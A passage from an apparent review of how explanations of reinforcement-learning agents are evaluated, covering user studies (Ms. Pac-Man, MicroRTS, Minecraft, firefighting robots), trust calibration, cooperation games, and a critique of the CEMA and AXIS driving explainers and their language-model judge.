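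None of these questions can fairly test an explanation that already contains the answer. For example, if a car announces that it will change lanes, asking people what it will do next only tests whether they heard the announcement.

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, asked 100 people to identify the goals of agents playing the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man. The researchers trained one agent to eat dots, one to eat energy pills and ghosts, one to survive, and one to lose a life as quickly as possible. Participants saw a moment from a game with an explanation and picked the agent's goal from the four. Each person answered four questions with each kind of explanation, then rated that kind from 1 to 5.

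| Explanation | Correct goal | Confidence in answers | Helped me understand the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.48 | 3.56 |
| Forecast of the agent's rewards | 34.9% | 2.94 | 3.01 |
| Description of its next action | 28.7% | 3.25 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 2.98 | 3.23 |

Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. There was no group without explanations, but the description of the next action is the kind of plain description that Gyevnar and Towers suggest as a baseline. Accuracy was 24 percentage points higher with the video than with this description, and 6 points higher with the forecast. The forecast helped mainly with the agent that was trying to lose a life, because only that agent expected negative rewards. People shown the forecast identified that agent half the time, but did little better than guessing for the other three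 goals.

The video may have worked because it showed people more of the agent's behaviour, and a longer clip made without any explanatory method might have done just as well.

Saliency maps did worst, and the most popular answer was wrong for every goal. Towers and colleagues suggest that the features people thought mattered for a goal differed from those the neural network used. A person who sees a ghost highlighted on the map might assume the agent is hunting it, when the agent could equally be running away from it or trying to get caught.

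### Eight experts and a causal graph

Madumal and colleagues had to draw their causal graph by hand. *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) presents a method that learns such a graph from recorded games. Its main example is MicroRTS, a small strategy game in which two players each control many units. Experts first choose the graph's features, such as the number of workers or barracks on each side. For every pair of features, a statistical model estimates how raising one would change the other while the rest stay the same. The program draws an arrow between them if at least 97.5 per cent of the estimates have the same sign.

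The *global* causal graph summarises all the recorded games. A *local* causal graph describes one moment and puts a number on each arrow. In one example, the arrows run from blue barracks to more blue ranged units, and from those to fewer red heavy units. This suggests the blue agent can weaken its opponent by building barracks and then ranged units. The agent did so, and one of the ranged units later destroyed a red heavy unit.

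Zhang and colleagues report predictions by the program, predictions by people, and people's ratings, which are easy to mix up:

| Task | Who or what did it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Predict an agent's action in four test environments | The causal models | 86–91% correct |
| Predict what would happen in MicroRTS | 8 experienced strategy-game players | 8 of 8 correct with a local graph, 4 of 8 without |
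| Rate the local graphs from 1 to 5 | The same 8 players | Averages of 4.00 to 4.75 |
| Rate the global graphs from 1 to 5 | The same 8 players | Averages of 3.75 to 4.50 |

Only the second row is about whether the explanations help people predict the agent. Each player answered different questions with and without a local graph. Without it, they could look back at earlier moments of the game and see scores for how much each feature mattered. Assuming each player answered one question in each condition, four players were right only with the graph, and none were right only without it. A split this uneven would occur by chance one time in eight. Zhang and colleagues call the study exploratory.

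The questions also gave players with the local graph an advantage. One question was which type of friendly unit would be affected first if the enemy built more heavy units. Players with the graph could look for an arrow leading from enemy heavy units, while the others had to work out the answer from the game.

The ratings are high, but they have no comparison because the players did not rate the alternative. One player was at first confused by two arrows, which meant that heavy units reduce the number of ranged units and vice versa. The experimenter explained that this was a trade-off in what the agent produces. Both arrows disappear from the global graph when the program applies a stricter threshold of 99 per cent, so the pattern they describe might be weak, even if it is explained clearly.

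### When ratings miss the difference

Several of these experiments measured both accuracy and opinions, using satisfaction and trust questions like those in the rating studies.

| Comparison | Correct answers | Ratings significantly higher on |
|---|---|---|
| Madumal and colleagues: causal explanation or none | 68% or 53% | Sufficient detail |
| Boggess and colleagues, 2022: chart or animation | 90% or 45% | Completeness |
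| Boggess and colleagues, 2022: filtered or unfiltered | 87% or 38% | All seven scales |
| Boggess and colleagues, 2025: team summary or separate charts | 71% or 52% | Completeness |

In three of the four comparisons, people gave clearly more correct answers with one explanation but did not rate it significantly higher for helping them understand the agents. In the 2025 experiment, Boggess and colleagues told participants their scores before asking for ratings, so ignorance of their scores does not explain the mismatch there. The researchers suggest that participants may have liked the familiar flowchart style of the separate charts. Ratings and accuracy agreed in the fourth comparison, where the worse explanation left out essential facts and added irrelevant ones.

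The Ms. Pac-Man experiment shows most clearly that people can misjudge how much an explanation helps them. They said that the description of the next action helped them almost as much as the video, but they identified the goal only about half as often with the description. When people were very confident in their answers, they were right 60 per cent of the time with the video and only 21 per cent of the time with the description. The second figure is worse than guessing, so an operator who relied on such confidence would be most likely to go wrong when they felt surest.

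### Predicting without knowing why

A sceptic could accept all these results but object that predicting an agent's behaviour is not the same as understanding it. The participant who expected Anderson and colleagues' agent to attack the enemy with the lowest health correctly predicted its action but misunderstood the reason for it. The agent was maximising its future score, and the weakest enemy happened to be the best target.

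New situations can expose this kind of mistake. At a later decision, the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies. Another participant also expected it to choose the one with the lowest health, but this time the rule failed. If every question had resembled the earlier decision, researchers could not have distinguished participants who used this rule from those who understood the agent.

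Interventions are more precise because the researcher changes one thing at a time. For example, researchers can also use the gentle-braking test of vehicle 0's reasons to ask passengers what the car will do. Only those who think it changes lanes to save time should still predict a lane change.

Researchers can also test their own explanations by using them to predict what an agent will do. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how other researchers had used saliency maps to explain game-playing agents, and found that many of the explanations were subjective and impossible to falsify. They propose turning each explanation into a claim about what the agent would do if the game were different, and then changing the game to test it. They conclude that saliency maps are better for suggesting explanations than for supporting them.

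However, some facts about an agent's reasons rarely affect what it does. Anderson and colleagues' agent predicted large penalties for harming its friends, even when it was attacking an enemy. This error was left over from training, when the agent had sometimes attacked friends at random. Only eight participants noticed it, all of whom had seen reward bars. The trained agent seemed never to attack a friend if it had an alternative, so asking participants to predict its next move would probably not have revealed who had noticed the flaw.

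One remedy is to ask people for reasons as well as predictions. In *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), 30 people predicted what StarCraft II agents would do and then explained the agents' behaviour in their own words. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), 70 people had to identify what had caused an agent to fail, which would be difficult for someone who had only learned the agent's habits.

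People who predict an agent well and give the reasons they were taught may still be repeating an unfaithful explanation. Zhang and colleagues say that their causal graphs are meant to match the agent's behaviour in the recorded games, not its internal reasoning. In the MicroRTS games, the agent always played against the same program. Someone who had memorised the graph might predict the agent well against that opponent but badly against one that played differently, so a new opponent would be a good next test.

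## Experiments on explanations in teams of people and agents

People who work alongside an agent also have their own jobs to do. An explanation that improves their score in a prediction test may slow the team down because it takes time to read, or may lead them to follow the agent when it is wrong. Researchers look for these effects in team experiments by recording what people do and how well the job turns out.

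### Following an agent too often or too rarely

Trust is an attitude, whereas reliance is behaviour. A driver may distrust a navigation agent and still take its route because they are late. Over-reliance means following an agent when it is wrong, and under-reliance means overruling it when it is right. Researchers can count both if they know the right answer to every decision. Suppose an agent advises a person on 100 decisions, each with two options, and is right about 80 of them (the figures are invented):

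| | Person follows | Person overrules |
|---|---|---|
| Agent is right | 68 | 12 (under-reliance) |
| Agent is wrong | 14 (over-reliance) | 6 |

The person follows 68 of the 80 pieces of right advice (85 per cent) and 14 of the 20 pieces of wrong advice (70 per cent). A simple measure of calibrated trust is the difference between these percentages, here 15 points. Someone who always followed the agent would score 0, as would, on average, someone who tossed a coin each time. Because there are only two options, overruling wrong advice produces the right decision, so the person makes 68 + 6 = 74 right decisions.

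Now suppose the agent's developers try out two kinds of explanation.

| | Follows right advice | Follows wrong advice | Difference | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 85% | 70% | 15 points | 74 |
| Explanation A | 95% | 90% | 5 points | 78 |
| Explanation B | 85% | 50% | 35 points | 78 |

Explanation A makes people more willing to accept any advice from the agent, while Explanation B helps them spot its mistakes. People catch 2 of the agent's 20 mistakes with Explanation A and 10 with Explanation B. Teams make the same number of right decisions with either explanation, so a developer who measured only the team's success could not tell the two explanations apart.

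In every row, the person would have made more right decisions, 80 in all, by following the agent each time. Real teams often have this problem. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analysed 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with an AI system did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two would have done alone. The combination tended to do worse than the AI system alone when the AI system was the better of the two, but better than the person alone when the person was.

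Explanations made no significant difference to these results. However, this finding comes from comparing experiments that also differed in their tasks and participants, and an average over many kinds of explanation could hide some that work like A and others that work like B. Most of the results came from decision tasks. In a shared physical task, a person may have no advice to accept or reject, and has to fit their own actions around the agent's.

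### Building a house together

*The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022) studied such a task in the video game Minecraft. In this early experiment, the agent followed hand-written rules instead of using a language model. A person and the agent had to build a house from 89 parts. The agent could gather wood and stone and make tools and planks, but only the person could build. They passed materials to each other through a chest.

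The agent used two small decision trees, each a short series of questions with four possible results. One tree guessed what the person was doing, and the other used that guess to choose the agent's next action. Participants worked under three conditions:

- no explanation;
- a short phrase with the result, such as "Chop Birch Wood";
- a diagram of the decision tree, with the path the agent had taken highlighted.

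The phrase shows only what the agent is doing, while the tree also shows why. In every condition, people could see the agent's view of the game.

In the first experiment, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play under each condition, with a break for questions every two minutes. Some questions were about the current situation, such as how much wood was in the chest. Neither the phrase nor the tree helped significantly with these. Both helped people answer questions about how the agent made decisions, such as whether it took the person's crafting into account. Only the tree significantly improved answers about what the agent would do next or in different circumstances. One of these questions was how a player could get the agent to chop wood when the chest already held ten pieces.

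A second experiment tested whether this knowledge helped people build faster. Thirty people aged 18 to 23 first built the house alone, then built it with the agent under each condition in random order. Paleja and colleagues told them they would meet three different agents, although all three had the same policy. After looking at the solo building times, the researchers divided the participants into 17 experts and 13 novices. Even the novices had played Minecraft for at least 20 hours.

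Novices finished significantly faster with the phrase than with either the tree or no explanation. They were not significantly faster with the tree than with no explanation, even though the tree was the only explanation that improved predictions in the first experiment. Experts were significantly slower with explanations than without them. They were also slower when the display included the agent's guess about what they were doing, but this comparison is between two small groups of different people.

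Paleja and colleagues suggest that the experts lost more time attending to the explanations than they gained from them. The agent was designed to be helpful, and the researchers had adjusted its rules in a pilot study with 30 people, so an experienced player could probably guess most of what it would do. Their suggestion is plausible, but scores on a standard workload questionnaire did not differ significantly between the conditions. The experts may instead have spent time trying to steer the agent once they knew its rules. Recording where players looked and how often they changed what they were doing would help distinguish these possibilities.

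Participants rated the agent with the tree as more intelligent and a better teammate than the agent without an explanation, and said they felt closer to it. Experts and novices gave similar ratings. A company that relied on these ratings would choose the tree for everyone, even though the phrase was better for novices and no explanation was better for experts.

### When to explain, and how much

An explanation is likely to be more useful when a person could have guessed less about the agent. Raymond, Gunes and Prorok (2019) found some support for this in *Culture-Based Explainable Human-Agent Deconfliction*, using a task where people and agents had to keep out of each other's way. The agents justified their decisions by citing the rules that applied. Explanations improved people's performance significantly more when the system was more complex. They also made the task seem less challenging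 when the rules were complex.

However, people may have the least time to read explanations in complex situations. Pandeva, citing van der Waa and colleagues, notes that people under stress and a heavy workload seldom read them. Woodgate and colleagues recommend simple explanations for quick decisions and fuller ones when there is more time. They also suggest that an agent could explain itself unasked when it predicts that somebody will misunderstand what it is doing.

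The Minecraft agent could, for example, give no explanation while it fetched the wood the builder expected, and explain itself when it switched to stone. It would need to know what the builder expects, which is harder than guessing whether they are building or crafting. Woodgate and colleagues did not test these ideas, and the builders in the Minecraft experiment had an explanation on screen throughout.

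### Depending on a rescue robot

How much a person needs to know also depends on how much they need the agent. If a person and a robot can each carry victims out of a building alone, the person can often ignore the robot. If they have to lift a victim together, the person must know where the robot is going and when it will arrive.

In simulations at Delft University of Technology, Verhagen varied this dependence and found that it changed how transparency and explanations affected teamwork. An explanation that helps one team may therefore be of little use to another team that has the same robot but divides the work differently.

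Dependence also affected how well people adjusted their trust. Verhagen calls this first evidence and suggests that acting jointly with an agent makes trust more accurate. One possible reason is that a person lifting a victim with a robot sees at once if it lets go, while someone working in another room may learn of a robot's failure much later or never. If so, a few shared tasks during training might teach a firefighter more about a robot's limits than a written explanation would.

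Verhagen also studied how much autonomy an agent should have in morally sensitive situations. People preferred to be more involved rather than give the agent more autonomy. When the agent explained the possible consequences of a decision, people took on more moral responsibility for it. This is desirable if they can still change the decision. But if they have only a few seconds and no way to check the agent's forecast, the explanation may mainly shift the blame onto them.

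Verhagen then designed a system called TEAMS for controlling a real firefighting robot. Firefighters usually steer such robots by camera, which is difficult in smoke. The TEAMS robot proposes an intermediate destination, explains the choice and drives there by itself. The operator can object to the proposal before the robot arrives. Verhagen concludes that the system needs further refinement and that its users need training. One limitation he lists is that his research studied pairs of one person and one agent, so it doesn't show how a crew would share a robot's explanations.

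### Moral decisions in a burning building

*Influence of Global Explanations on Human Supervision and Trust in Agent* (Pandeva, 2024), a bachelor's thesis at Delft, reports an experiment on whether the scope of an explanation matters. Forty people supervised a simulated robot as it searched 14 offices for victims of a fire. The robot had to make decisions such as whether to extinguish the fire first or evacuate a victim. It calculated how morally sensitive each decision was from features such as the temperature and the number of victims. If the sensitivity exceeded a threshold, the robot handed the decision to the person. Otherwise it decided by itself, but the person could take over.

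Twenty people received local explanations, which showed how each feature contributed to a particular result. The other 20 received global explanations, which added a general statement about the robot's behaviour. The groups did not differ significantly in their satisfaction, in their trust in the robot's abilities or morals, or in how often they took decisions away from it.

This does not establish Pandeva's conclusion that the two kinds of explanation work equally well. With 20 people in each group, an experiment has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is very large, about 0.9 standard deviations. There was also no group without explanations, so participants may have given high ratings because the robot behaved competently, a possibility she raises herself.

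The global explanations could also mislead people who read them quickly. Two of them concerned whether to send a firefighter in to rescue a victim when the temperature was above a threshold. People read that the moral sensitivity was *below* the robot's threshold in 76.92 per cent of cases if the victim was close to the fire, and *above* it in 30.77 per cent of cases if the victim was far away. The robot would therefore keep the decision in about 77 per cent of cases at a short distance and 69 per cent at a long one, but the switch from "below" to "above" might lead a quick reader to conclude that distance largely determines who decides. The percentages also came from trying every combination of values in the formula, so they do not describe how often such situations arise in fires.

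The number of times people took over does not measure calibrated trust either. Measuring that would require knowing which decisions were right, and people can reasonably disagree about whether to risk a firefighter's life to save a victim's. For decisions like these, researchers could instead check whether people overrule the robot more often when its choice conflicts with priorities they stated beforehand.

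### Telling people an agent's strategy

Explanations also affect cooperation, since people may behave differently towards an agent once they know what it will do. Tulli, Correia and colleagues studied this in *Effects of Agents’ Transparency on Teamwork*, using a five-round game. In each round, a person in a mixed team of people and agents chose between contributing to the team's goal and pursuing their own. Some agents always cooperated, some played more selfishly, and some played tit for tat, copying what others did before. In one of two online experiments, the researchers varied whether the agents were open about their strategies.

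Woodgate and colleagues report that this openness increased people's trust in the individualistic agents but reduced their trust in the ones that always cooperated. It had the same effects on how much people felt they belonged to a group with the agents and on how human the agents seemed to them.

Perhaps an agent that admits to playing for itself seems honest and predictable. An agent that says it will cooperate whatever happens may seem mechanical, because it does not respond to what its teammates do. Whatever the reason for the ratings, they do not show that people's trust became better calibrated. A player could rightly trust a selfish agent to do what it said and still be unwise to count on it to contribute.

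A public goods game shows how the same disclosure could change people's behaviour. Suppose four players each receive 10 tokens per round and decide how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and shares it equally, so each token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to every player. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends the round with 16 tokens. A player who keeps all 10 while the others contribute everything ends with 10 + 12 = 22 tokens.

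Suppose a player who cares only about their own winnings learns that the other three always give everything. This player can take the extra 6 tokens every round without consequences, so disclosure gives them a reason to exploit the others.

If the other three instead match the group's average contribution in the previous round, a player who keeps 10 tokens once still gains 6 immediately. But each of the others then gives 2.5 tokens less in the next round, which costs the player 3 tokens. The player loses another 2.25 in the round after that, and the losses approach 12 in total even if the player goes back to giving everything. With at least three rounds left, these losses exceed the initial gain, so disclosure gives even a selfish player a reason to cooperate. This works only if enough of the group reacts. If one agent matches the average and the other two players always give everything,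 the eventual loss is only about 1.3 tokens.

Experiments with human teams suggest that seeing teammates' decisions can help or harm cooperation. In *See No Evil*, Steiger and Zultan (2011) let team members see none, some or all of the decisions made before their own. When later members could see earlier decisions, the first to decide cooperated more in order to encourage the rest, but an early refusal to cooperate could spread to later members. In a dilemma like the public goods game, showing only some of the earlier decisions best balanced these effects. Early members cooperated more than when nobody could see any decisions, and late members cooperated more than when they could see all of them. If the same holds in mixed teams, announcing an agent's early mistake to everyone could do more damage than the mistake itself.

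People also respond to knowing that others can watch them. In *Should transparency be (in-)transparent?* (2021), members of human teams could monitor one another. In the first five of 15 rounds, they cooperated 73 per cent of the time when the monitoring was open and 56 per cent when it was not. The gap had narrowed by the last five rounds (73 and 64 per cent), when members had seen more of each other's behaviour. An agent that tells its teammates what it records about them might have a similar effect, especially in a newly formed team.

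A simpler disclosure is telling people that a team member is an AI system. Woodgate and colleagues cite work in which agents that can recognise members of their own tribe cooperate with them and defect against outsiders. People might conceivably treat software as an outsider. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) tested this with groups of three people and one programmed agent, who played ten rounds of a public goods game. Some groups heard that the fourth player was human, and others heard that it was an AI system. The agent always gave everything, always gave nothing, or matched the group's previous average.

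The group's behaviour predicted how much people cooperated, but the label did not. But players received anonymous feedback about the group as a whole, so they could not attribute a low total to the AI player. The label might matter more on a platform that shows what each player did.

Each agent in these games followed a rule that its designers could state accurately in one sentence. A language-model teammate usually has no such rule. Its developer could disclose the instruction "cooperate with the team", but the agent might interpret that instruction differently from round to round. Its teammates would need evidence of how it had behaved in similar games before they could rely on the disclosure as much as on a rule such as "it matches last round's average".

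## Simulation tests of explanations for a single agent's action

Rerunning the lane change in a simulator can help an investigator find the reason for it or test one already proposed, such as that vehicle 0 changed lanes to avoid a delay. But even at a junction with three vehicles, the investigator could change dozens of things, and many of them will make some difference, so the investigator needs a rule for choosing which causes to mention.

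### Choosing among several causes

Tadeg Quillien and Christopher Lucas's counterfactual effect size model is a theory of how people make this choice. It assumes that people imagine many versions of an event, all fairly similar to what happened. They then judge how strongly each possible cause correlates with the outcome across those versions, and mention the causes with the strongest correlations.

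Gyevnár and colleagues give the example of a drunk driver who hits a tree. In imagined versions of the drive with a similar road and weather, the driver crashes when drunk but not when sober. Without the tree, the drunk driver would still have crashed. People therefore tend to blame the drinking rather than the tree.

The lane change is harder because vehicle 0 needed both a reason to move and a free lane to move into. Suppose somebody imagines 100 versions of it. In these invented figures, vehicle 1 slows down in 50 versions and the left lane is free in 90:

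| | Left lane free | Left lane blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle 1 slows down | 45 versions, vehicle 0 moves left in all | 5 versions, moves left in none |
| Vehicle 1 keeps its speed | 45 versions, moves left in none | 5 versions, moves left in none |

The lane change required both vehicle 1's slowing down and a free lane, so asking what would have prevented it does not distinguish between them. However, the lane change has a correlation of 0.90 with vehicle 1's slowing down and only 0.30 with the free lane, so the model predicts that people will say vehicle 0 moved because vehicle 1 slowed down.

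The ranking depends on which versions people imagine. If vehicle 1 slowed down in 90 of the 100 versions and the left lane was free in only 50, as it might be in heavy traffic, the two correlations would swap and "Because there was a gap" would be the better answer.

### A hundred simulated junctions

*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) implements this theory in a program called CEMA. When somebody asks about a vehicle's action, CEMA runs 100 simulations that start from a moment before the action. Each simulation samples the other vehicles' destinations and routes according to their probability. CEMA then compares the simulations in which the vehicle took the action with those in which it did not.

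To find the action's purpose, CEMA calculates how the vehicle's average rewards differ between the two sets of runs. It does this separately for journey time, acceleration, collisions and so on, then ranks the differences by size. To find how other vehicles influenced the action, it fits a simple statistical model to the same runs. The model predicts the action from features such as "vehicle 1 is slower than us", and CEMA ranks the features by their weight in the model.

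For the lane change, the largest difference was in journey time. CEMA answered that changing lanes would get the car to its goal sooner. When asked why, it answered that vehicle 1 would be slower, and when asked why again, that vehicle 1 would decelerate and turn right.

Gyevnar and colleagues tested CEMA in four scenarios, and its answers agreed with experts' explanations in all of them. It still found the main causes when they added lanes and increased the number of vehicles to 20, which gave it 180 features to choose from. Its ranking of causes changed little when they used as few as five simulated runs or made the predictions about other drivers less accurate.

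However, a correlation does not show which event caused the other. CEMA includes what the other vehicles do during and after the action. If a car in the left lane brakes whenever vehicle 0 moves in front of it, its braking will be correlated with the lane change but will not have caused it.

In a rating study, 200 people each read ten explanations per scenario, drawn from a set of five by CEMA and 25 of the best written by humans. Ratings for CEMA's explanations did not differ significantly from those for the human-written ones overall, and were higher when nothing identified the explanations as CEMA's. People who filled in a trust questionnaire after reading explanations reported slightly more trust than people who filled it in beforehand. But most of the explanations in the set were written by humans, so these may have contributed as much to the increase as CEMA's did.

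CEMA also needs a lot of preparation. Someone must choose the features and supply a model that estimates the probability of each possible future. In these tests, the researchers also translated each question into features by hand.

### AXIS: a language model questions the simulator

The later system, AXIS, uses a language model for much of this work. The model takes the question in ordinary English and selects which changes to simulate. Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS on the ten driving scenarios.

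Gyevnár and colleagues first define what the best possible explainer would be. An explanation function *E* takes a query *q* about an agent's actions and the history of the system's states up to time *t*, written *s*₁:ₜ, and produces an explanation. A function *R* gives each explanation a score for quality. The optimal *E* is the one that maximises

Σₜ Σ_q ∫ *p*(*q*, *s*₁:ₜ) *R*(*E*(*q*, *s*₁:ₜ) ‖ *q*) d*s*₁:ₜ.

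This is the total quality of the explanations over all queries and histories, weighted by their probability, so common questions count more than rare ones.

The definition depends almost entirely on *R* but doesn't specify what *R* measures, which could be fidelity, usefulness or people's preferences. As written, *R* depends only on the query and the explanation, so "Vehicle 1 braked" would get the same score whether or not vehicle 1 had braked. A measure of fidelity would also need the history, which the judge did receive in the experiment.

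Nobody can calculate this maximum in practice, so AXIS approximates it through a series of questions to a simulator. The simulator works with steering angles and accelerations, which language models handle badly in long sequences. AXIS therefore groups them into named manoeuvres such as "change lane left" or "stop". The language model can use four queries:

| Query | What the simulator does |
|---|---|
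| *add* | Adds a vehicle with a given starting point and destination |
| *remove* | Reruns the scenario without a given vehicle |
| *whatif* | Makes a vehicle carry out given manoeuvres from a given time |
| *what* | Reports what a vehicle was doing at a given time |

After receiving the question and a description of the events, AXIS goes through up to ten rounds:

1. The language model picks a query, or stops if it needs no more information.
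2. The simulator runs the altered scenario to its end, with the other vehicles free to react.
3. AXIS turns the resulting movements, manoeuvres and rewards into text.
4. The language model writes a provisional explanation.

After the last round, the language model writes a final explanation from everything it has gathered. In the tests, the models used about five rounds on average.

Gyevnár and colleagues illustrate the process with the lane change:

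| Query | Result | Provisional conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| *what* was vehicle 1 doing at time 40? | It was changing to the right lane | Vehicle 1 was merging into vehicle 0's lane |
| *remove* vehicle 1 | Vehicle 0 stays in its lane | The lane change was a response to vehicle 1 |
| *whatif* vehicle 0 had stayed in its lane? | Both vehicles continue in the same lane | Staying would have been less safe and less efficient |
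| *what* was vehicle 2 doing at time 60? | It was giving way | Vehicle 2 had no influence |

The final explanation is that vehicle 1's earlier lane change blocked vehicle 0's path and slowed it down.

The second query is good evidence because it changes something and vehicle 0 reacts. It also avoids CEMA's difficulty with the direction of cause and effect, since the change came first. But removing vehicle 1 removes both its lane change and its braking, so the result does not show which of them mattered. A *whatif* query that made vehicle 1 cut in and then hold its speed would separate their effects.

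The last conclusion does not follow from its query, because learning that vehicle 2 was giving way does not show what vehicle 0 would have done without vehicle 2. The conclusion is probably true, but the language model should have tested it by removing vehicle 2.

AXIS does not calculate the correlations that the effect size model describes. It varies the circumstances, an idea taken from that theory, and then uses the language model to select the result that matters most. CEMA's calculation is easier to check because anyone can repeat it and get nearly the same ranking.

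### What the test found

Gyevnár and colleagues tried AXIS with five language models and up to five vehicles. The ten scenarios came with 22 questions in all. They read the explanations themselves, varied the models and settings to see whether the answers held up, and collected three kinds of score:

- *preference*, the combined answer to four questions about satisfaction, detail, completeness and trust;
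- *correctness*, or agreement with an expert's description of the scenario;
- *prediction* of vehicle 0's goal and next action, each from four options.

For comparison, each language model also explained the scenarios without the simulator. A second comparison, used only for prediction, included no explanation. The table shows each model's results without AXIS, then with it. The counts of correct answers are calculated from the published percentages.

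| Language model | Preference (1–5) | Correctness (1–5) | Right goals (of 22) | Right actions (of 22) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2.86 → 2.50 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 13 → 16 | 13 → 16 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.69 → 3.49 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 11 → 16 | 13 → 10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.81 → 2.36 | 3.14 → 3.59 | 10 → 14 | 6 → 14 |
| o4-mini | 3.19 → 3.15 | 3.59 → 4.23 | 12 → 15 | 13 → 12 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.33 → 3.37 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 11 → 11 | 13 → 11 |

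The article's list of models includes OpenAI's o1, but the table has o4-mini instead. Gyevnár and colleagues presumably used o4-mini, because the results for each scenario in their appendix are also for that model.

Correctness rose for all five models. The article reports increases of between 7.67 and 17.83 per cent, but the figures in its table give increases of about 7 to 21 per cent. Goal prediction improved for four models and stayed the same for the fifth. Preference and action prediction each fell for three models.

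Explanations written without the simulator did not improve prediction. Averaged over the five models, predictions of the goal were correct 52 per cent of the time with these explanations and 56 per cent with no explanation. With AXIS explanations, 65 per cent were correct, a gain of about 9 points over no explanation. The gain for predicting the next action was only about 4 points.

The gain in goal prediction may come partly from explanations that state the goal. The simulator runs each altered scenario to its end, so the language model can often get vehicle 0's destination from the results and include it in the explanation.

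The quoted explanations also leave the purpose of the lane change unclear. All those written with AXIS correctly name vehicle 1. But GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama wrote that vehicle 0 wanted to avoid a "potential conflict", which a reader could take to mean a crash. The expert's description mentions only being slowed down.

### Strange drivers and hidden cars

In two scenarios, a driver behaved irrationally. In one, vehicle 1 stopped at a crossroads as if to let others pass, so vehicle 0 began its turn. Vehicle 1 then drove straight on and the two collided. In three other scenarios, vehicle 0 responded to a vehicle it could not see. For example, it saw a car on the main road stop for no visible reason, inferred that something was coming from behind a building, and waited.

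Gyevnár and colleagues found that the language models' explanations mostly left out the irrational driving and covered only what vehicle 0 did. The explanations seemed to be based on everybody following the rules, and never covered what would happen if somebody did not. When a vehicle was hidden, the models either missed it or treated every vehicle except vehicle 0 as hidden, even though their instructions warned that some vehicles might be hidden.

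In the simulator, a *whatif* query can make a car drive badly, and an *add* query can put a car behind the building. The language models did not use the queries in these ways, which is worrying because accident investigators would want an explanation most often when somebody had driven badly or been hard to see.

The correctness scores do not reflect these failures. Averaging the appendix's results over models and rounds gives 3.4 for the ordinary scenarios, 3.8 for those with irrational drivers and 3.4 for those with hidden vehicles. The failures were clearer from goal prediction in two of the hard cases. With AXIS's explanations, the predicted goal was right about 17 per cent of the time for the collision and 16 per cent for the car behind the building, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

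### A language model as the judge

Another language model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, gave all the scores and made all the predictions in this test, and no people took part. Gyevnár and colleagues cite early evidence that language models can stand in for paid raters, but they call it preliminary and say that a study with people should follow.

The judge often scored explanations lower for leaving out exact times and distances, which people may find superfluous. AXIS had instructed the language models not to include raw data, so some of them scored lower for following instructions. The falls in preference are therefore weak evidence that people would like these explanations less. Long explanations from the reasoning models also seemed to confuse the judge, which may be why those models did worse at prediction than at correctness.

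Correctness is less subjective, because the judge could compare explanations with an expert's description. But the descriptions contain at least one mistake. In the first scenario, vehicle 0 moves to the right lane to turn right, while the description given to the judge has it moving left, so an accurate explanation could have lost marks.

A more serious problem is that Gyevnár and colleagues selected AXIS's explanations using the same scores they reported. AXIS wrote an explanation in every round, and they chose the one with the highest combined score for preference and correctness. Each language model working alone had only one attempt. If a judge gave scores from 1 to 5 at random, single explanations would average 3, but the best of five would average about 4.6.

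The appendix gives average scores over all rounds, which allow an estimate of how much this matters. The last column below weights each scenario by its number of questions.

| Language model | Gain in correctness, best round | Gain in correctness, all rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +0.23 | +0.22 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +0.55 | +0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.45 | +0.03 |
| o4-mini | +0.64 | +0.26 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +0.27 | −0.07 |

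The average gain falls by half, from 0.43 to 0.22. This estimate slightly understates AXIS's performance because it includes explanations written after a single query. It would be fairest to score only the final explanation, since that is the only one a user would receive.

Accuracy in predicting goals depends less on which rounds are counted. It was about 64 per cent over all rounds, almost the same as in the selected rounds. Gyevnár and colleagues did not use the predictions to select rounds, so the improvement in goal prediction is the more trustworthy of the two.

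Even so, the experiment is small. None of the five gains in correctness is as large as two standard errors of the difference, if the errors are treated as independent. Only three of the 20 comparisons in the main table exceed that: DeepSeek-V3's rise in preference, Llama's fall in preference and Llama's rise in action prediction. The standard errors probably understate the uncertainty about goals, because vehicle 0 has the same goal in every question about a scenario, so the 22 questions cover only ten goals. Gyevnár and colleagues also used three of the ten scenarios to decide what information AXIS should give the language models, so those three were not a fresh test.

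The article does not compare its method with CEMA, although CEMA explained the same planner's decisions and the article's ten scenarios include CEMA's four. Running both methods on those four would show whether selecting causes with the language model works better than selecting them by correlation.

A different kind of test would rely less on the judge's opinion. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic described CHIVE, a system that evaluates explanations of a language model's behaviour by whether they help predict what the model does when its input changes. In their example, Google's language model Gemma makes a coding error, and the proposed explanation is that some parameter names misled it. If so, renaming the parameters should prevent the error.

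The same approach would suit driving simulators. A judge could read only the explanation, predict what vehicle 0 does in several altered scenarios, and score a point for each correct prediction.

Simulating the other drivers is the harder problem on a real road. Planning programs drove all the vehicles in these tests, so the simulator could reproduce how each would react. Many of the drivers around a real driverless car are people, and a rerun without vehicle 1 can be no more accurate than the model of what those people would have done.

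### Inferring intentions by watching

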